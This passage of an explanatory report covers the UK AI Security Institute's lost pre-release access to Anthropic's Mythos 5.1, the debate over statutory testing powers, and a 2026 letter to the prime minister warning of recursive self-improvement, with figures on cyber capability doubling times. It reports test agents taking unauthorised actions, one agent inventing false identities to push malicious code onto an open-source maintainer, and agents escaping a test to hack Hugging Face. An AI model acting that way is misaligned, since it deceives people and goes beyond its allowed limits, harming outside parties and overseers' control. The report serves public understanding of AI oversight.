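By then he was dealing with a more public problem. Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. They share an underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted users do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable blocks (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

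The loss was significant because Mythos was the version with the dangerous abilities unlocked. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable's restrictions would have hidden some of the underlying model's abilities. In April AISI had tested an early version of the first Mythos, which became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

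AISI had also tested Mythos 5, the immediate predecessor. According to Ticong, Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI's researchers recorded in 122 runs of a cyber test. In one case an agent invented false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

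Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out. Its launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access. An explanation emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. In Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an unnamed official says the aim is to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applies to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

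American pressure is therefore the most likely cause, but it does not explain everything. AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Perhaps US officials had already finished reviewing Astra. Anthropic's pause on some outside cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident might also have contributed, although nobody involved has publicly connected the two.

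The British government responded mildly. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be "the source of solutions", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office stressed that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and pointed to the test of Astra. De Zoete acknowledged that his institute did not have access to the Anthropic model.

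The White House relented within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, and the next day Narayan confirmed that its pre-release testing would continue. The paper credited Narayan with lobbying for the change. De Zoete may have helped, since he was good at negotiating with foreign governments, but there is no public evidence that he did.

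Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from *Politico*'s story until the Americans restored access. The interruption lasted about 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. The settlement was also general, and it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Even if it did, it had missed the period before launch when its findings could most easily have changed the model's safeguards.

Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

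### The Business and Trade Committee's complaint

On 7 September, two days before Davey's question, Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to de Zoete to complain about AISI's handling of a meeting request. He said his committee had asked in July to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date in the autumn recess, when MPs leave Westminster for their party conferences. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

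De Zoete was only partly to blame. The committee had made its request before he became director, so his predecessor was responsible for the first weeks of delay. But he had been director for part of the summer, and the unsuitable date came during his tenure. It was an awkward mistake for someone who knew Westminster well, and for an institute that has no legal powers and so depends on its reputation.

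He does not appear to have replied publicly, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Byrne had asked for a meeting, which MPs may hold in private, so it might not have produced formal evidence even if it went ahead. The quarrel does not seem to have damaged the committee's opinion of AISI. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November 2026 under its new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the institute's "invaluable work".

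### Consent or legal powers

In the same report, the committee addressed an argument revived by the Mythos affair, over whether a testing body should depend on the consent of the companies it tests. It found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to examine models. It wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, that a company would disclose an incident, or that anyone would act if AISI and the developer disagreed about a model's safety. It recommended several kinds of legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

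Labour ministers had previously avoided the question of whether AISI would receive statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same answer in the House of Lords that October. Regulation at the point of use can deal with a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it does little about dangers that arise inside a developer's laboratory before anyone has bought the product.

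Events in the summer of 2026 made this weakness obvious. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Onwurah asked Narayan whether companies had to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos affair by writing that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

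Supporters of the voluntary system can point to the quality of the access it has produced. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had received models at several stages of development, unreleased versions, and internal security information. It said they had also worked with early safeguards and the data behind them, and that it had changed its defences in response. A law could fairly easily compel a developer to hand over a finished model, but it would be much harder to write one that made engineers share unfinished safeguards and discuss their weaknesses openly. A company facing a regulator might also tell its testers only what the law required.

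Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the US or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so that law would not have applied to it. A stronger law might have ordered Anthropic to hand over the model while the White House was asking it not to, and an American company would probably have followed the White House.

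Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the withheld model "just the start of what is to come" and argued that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He thought Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the decision a loss for safety more widely, because AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart.

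The Mythos affair therefore supports a legal right of access less than it first appears to, because the main obstacle was another government. The other gaps the committee identified make a stronger case for legal powers. A company may share a model out of goodwill, but AISI also needs to know about accidents the company would rather keep quiet, and somebody needs the authority to stop a release if the results are alarming. Mandatory incident reporting could exist alongside the voluntary agreements on testing. Even the Trump administration had moved towards mandatory reporting. On 9 October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

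Cavanaugh and Camilleri also regard the companies' goodwill as uncertain, and want AISI to make itself useful in ways that depend less on early access. They suggest building on Inspect, its free software for evaluating models, which several other national institutes already use, and helping set standards for British firms that test AI. They also propose research on how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, but warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly.

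AISI can also study open-weight models without asking permission, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In AISI's tests, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, losing access to a closed American model would delay AISI's understanding of such abilities by some months, and by then anyone could download a model with those abilities.

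## The November 2026 letter to the prime minister and de Zoete's stated views on AI risk

On Sunday 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about how quickly AI was advancing. The next day Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and his office published the whole letter that afternoon. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham told the committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it.

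### The argument of the letter

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. According to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they concluded that AI might improve too quickly for people to keep overseeing and controlling it, and that serious harm could follow. They prefaced this warning with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain".

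Oversight might keep pace with faster AI development if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. But de Zoete and Burnikell said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying the techniques will fail, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to work.

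They ended by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of companies approaching recursive self-improvement, might appear only "once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). That is a good reason for a government to prepare before it has proof. It also makes the warning hard to test, because a year without visible acceleration would be only weak evidence against it.

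### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and the resulting model helps them build the next one somewhat faster. This falls short of recursive self-improvement because people still choose the research and decide what to train.

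A loop of this kind can keep accelerating or level off, depending on how much each generation speeds up the next. If a company needs twelve months to build one model, and each new model halves the time needed for its successor, the following models take six months, three months and six weeks. In theory, the company gets through any number of generations within two years. But if good ideas get harder to find or the company runs short of computing power, the times might instead be twelve, nine, eight and seven and a half months. AI is still helping in this case, but progress settles at a somewhat faster pace.

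The best public evidence on the present speed-up came out in early November, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic had redacted parts of the study.

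Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not work on METR's study. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because the bottom of the study's range would be well short of a doubling.

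Even a confirmed doubling would not settle whether the gains compound. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that its interviewees accept that AI can improve AI development but disagree about whether each improvement helps produce the next. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. "Highly uncertain" is a cautious position by comparison, and probably the right one for a government institute.

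### The doubling time for cyber tasks

De Zoete and Burnikell also said that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). They said the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

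AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method behind these numbers. Researchers start with tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained computer system. They define each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then run a model on all the tasks and work out the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

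The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 16 minutes, meaning that it would usually succeed at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes. The researchers repeat this measurement for the leading models of each period and fit an exponential curve to the results, which gives the doubling time.

A small change in doubling time makes a large difference. If task length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year. The table applies this to a starting length of 16 minutes.

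| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Task length after one year | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 84 minutes | 7.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |

The last row uses AISI's exact estimate from February. The table shows only what would happen if each pace continued, since AISI warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

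AISI's estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, but the later estimate describes progress since late 2024. Most of that period had already passed when AISI made the first estimate, so part of the fall reflects a revised view of earlier progress rather than a sudden change of speed over the winter.

The revised figure is fairly robust. When AISI left out any single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks, which cover a broader skill, imply 4.2 months. The claim that progress has been even faster since February is harder to confirm, because the test is now too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, solved all six every time.

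It did so even though AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. When AISI published these results, it was unsure whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had tested several newer models by November, which may explain the letter's firmer wording.

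None of this measures how well AI would attack a real organisation. AISI's more realistic tests, called cyber ranges, include the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview first completed in April. A later version of the model completed that attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. But these networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. A real attacker has to gain access first and then avoid detection.

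The figures provide even less evidence about loss of control. They show what a model can do when someone tells it to hack a system, and a model could be very good at that without disobeying an instruction. Hacking is also different from AI research, so a short doubling time for hacking does not establish that recursive self-improvement is close. The figures are indirectly relevant because models that can work alone for longer are more useful to a company automating its research, and would be harder to contain if they misbehaved.

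### What Burnham added

After reading the sentence on recursive self-improvement, Burnham went further than the letter and told MPs that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed those words to AISI, but the transcript shows that they were Burnham's own comment between the two quotations. The phrase "dangerous tipping point" was also his.

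He also gave the most direct evidence of harm, saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That is worrying, but the scale is hard to judge without the totals, and some of the increase might come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

Burnham then proposed four principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails":

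- **Control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies.
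- **AI for good:** developers should aim for public benefits, such as advances in medicine, and keep their models away from "bad actors".

Independent verification is closest to AISI's existing work and would affect the companies most if governments enforced it. The fourth principle is an aspiration that would be hard to check.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. He had announced in September, before the letter, that he would use the G20 presidency to seek a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The letter probably added urgency to this existing plan, though *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) presents the commitment as following from the letter. Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world could not wait a year for the summit.

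The plan gives de Zoete's institute a larger diplomatic role. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

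### Too weak, too alarmed or too hard to enforce

Liam Byrne, whose committee had called for AI legislation less than two weeks earlier, welcomed the principles as echoing its report but questioned whether the companies would go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked what the companies had told the prime minister. Burnham replied that he had spoken to them directly, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought "intervention is needed". His reply was encouraging but included no promise from any company to accept outside checks.

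The principles offered little to those who wanted binding rules, and met neither of two earlier demands. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive AI legislation. Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI Bill, and the government has no timetable for one, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Also in September, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and urged Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government told them that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

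The opposite complaint, that Burnham's language was too alarmed, has some merit. "Tipping point" suggests that a runaway process is near, which the sceptics about compounding dispute and de Zoete and Burnikell left open. Burnham seems to have expected this objection, since he told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest that "all is doom". Some of his colleagues had a different objection, presumably that he should have noticed the issue sooner. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Enikos' Greek account of an analysis by *Politico*, reports that his remark that the issue's rise over four months had been "unbelievable" drew scorn in the WhatsApp chats of the more technically minded.

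Diplomacy may be the hardest part. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Most of the leading developers are American, so a compact without the US would leave out the companies it most needs to cover. Enikos also lists China's ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation, though Brown was responding to a crash that had already happened.

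### AISI's position and de Zoete's own

De Zoete wrote the letter with a colleague in his role as a director of AISI, and its "we believe" expresses the institute's judgement. Another director might well have sent a similar letter, because much of its content predates his directorship. AISI had produced both doubling-time estimates by February 2026, and in May it published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

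His years with Sunak are also a poor guide to his personal views. He helped carry out Sunak's AI policy, but as a civil servant he may not have agreed with every part of it. His investment post under Labour and his stakes in start-ups suggest some sympathy with the industry, but he could still think its most advanced products are dangerous.

Comparing 2023 with 2026 therefore shows a change in the government's position more than in his. In 2023 officials treated AI that builds AI as something to watch for. In 2026 the institute he ran told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding them up. The letter doesn't show whether de Zoete himself became more worried over that period or had expected this all along.

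The letter is also a poor guide to what de Zoete thinks the state should do. The passages Burnham read out describe a danger but do not propose a law, a pause or a ban. The four principles and the decision to put an international agreement ahead of an AI Bill were Burnham's, and de Zoete's name on the letter does not commit him to either.
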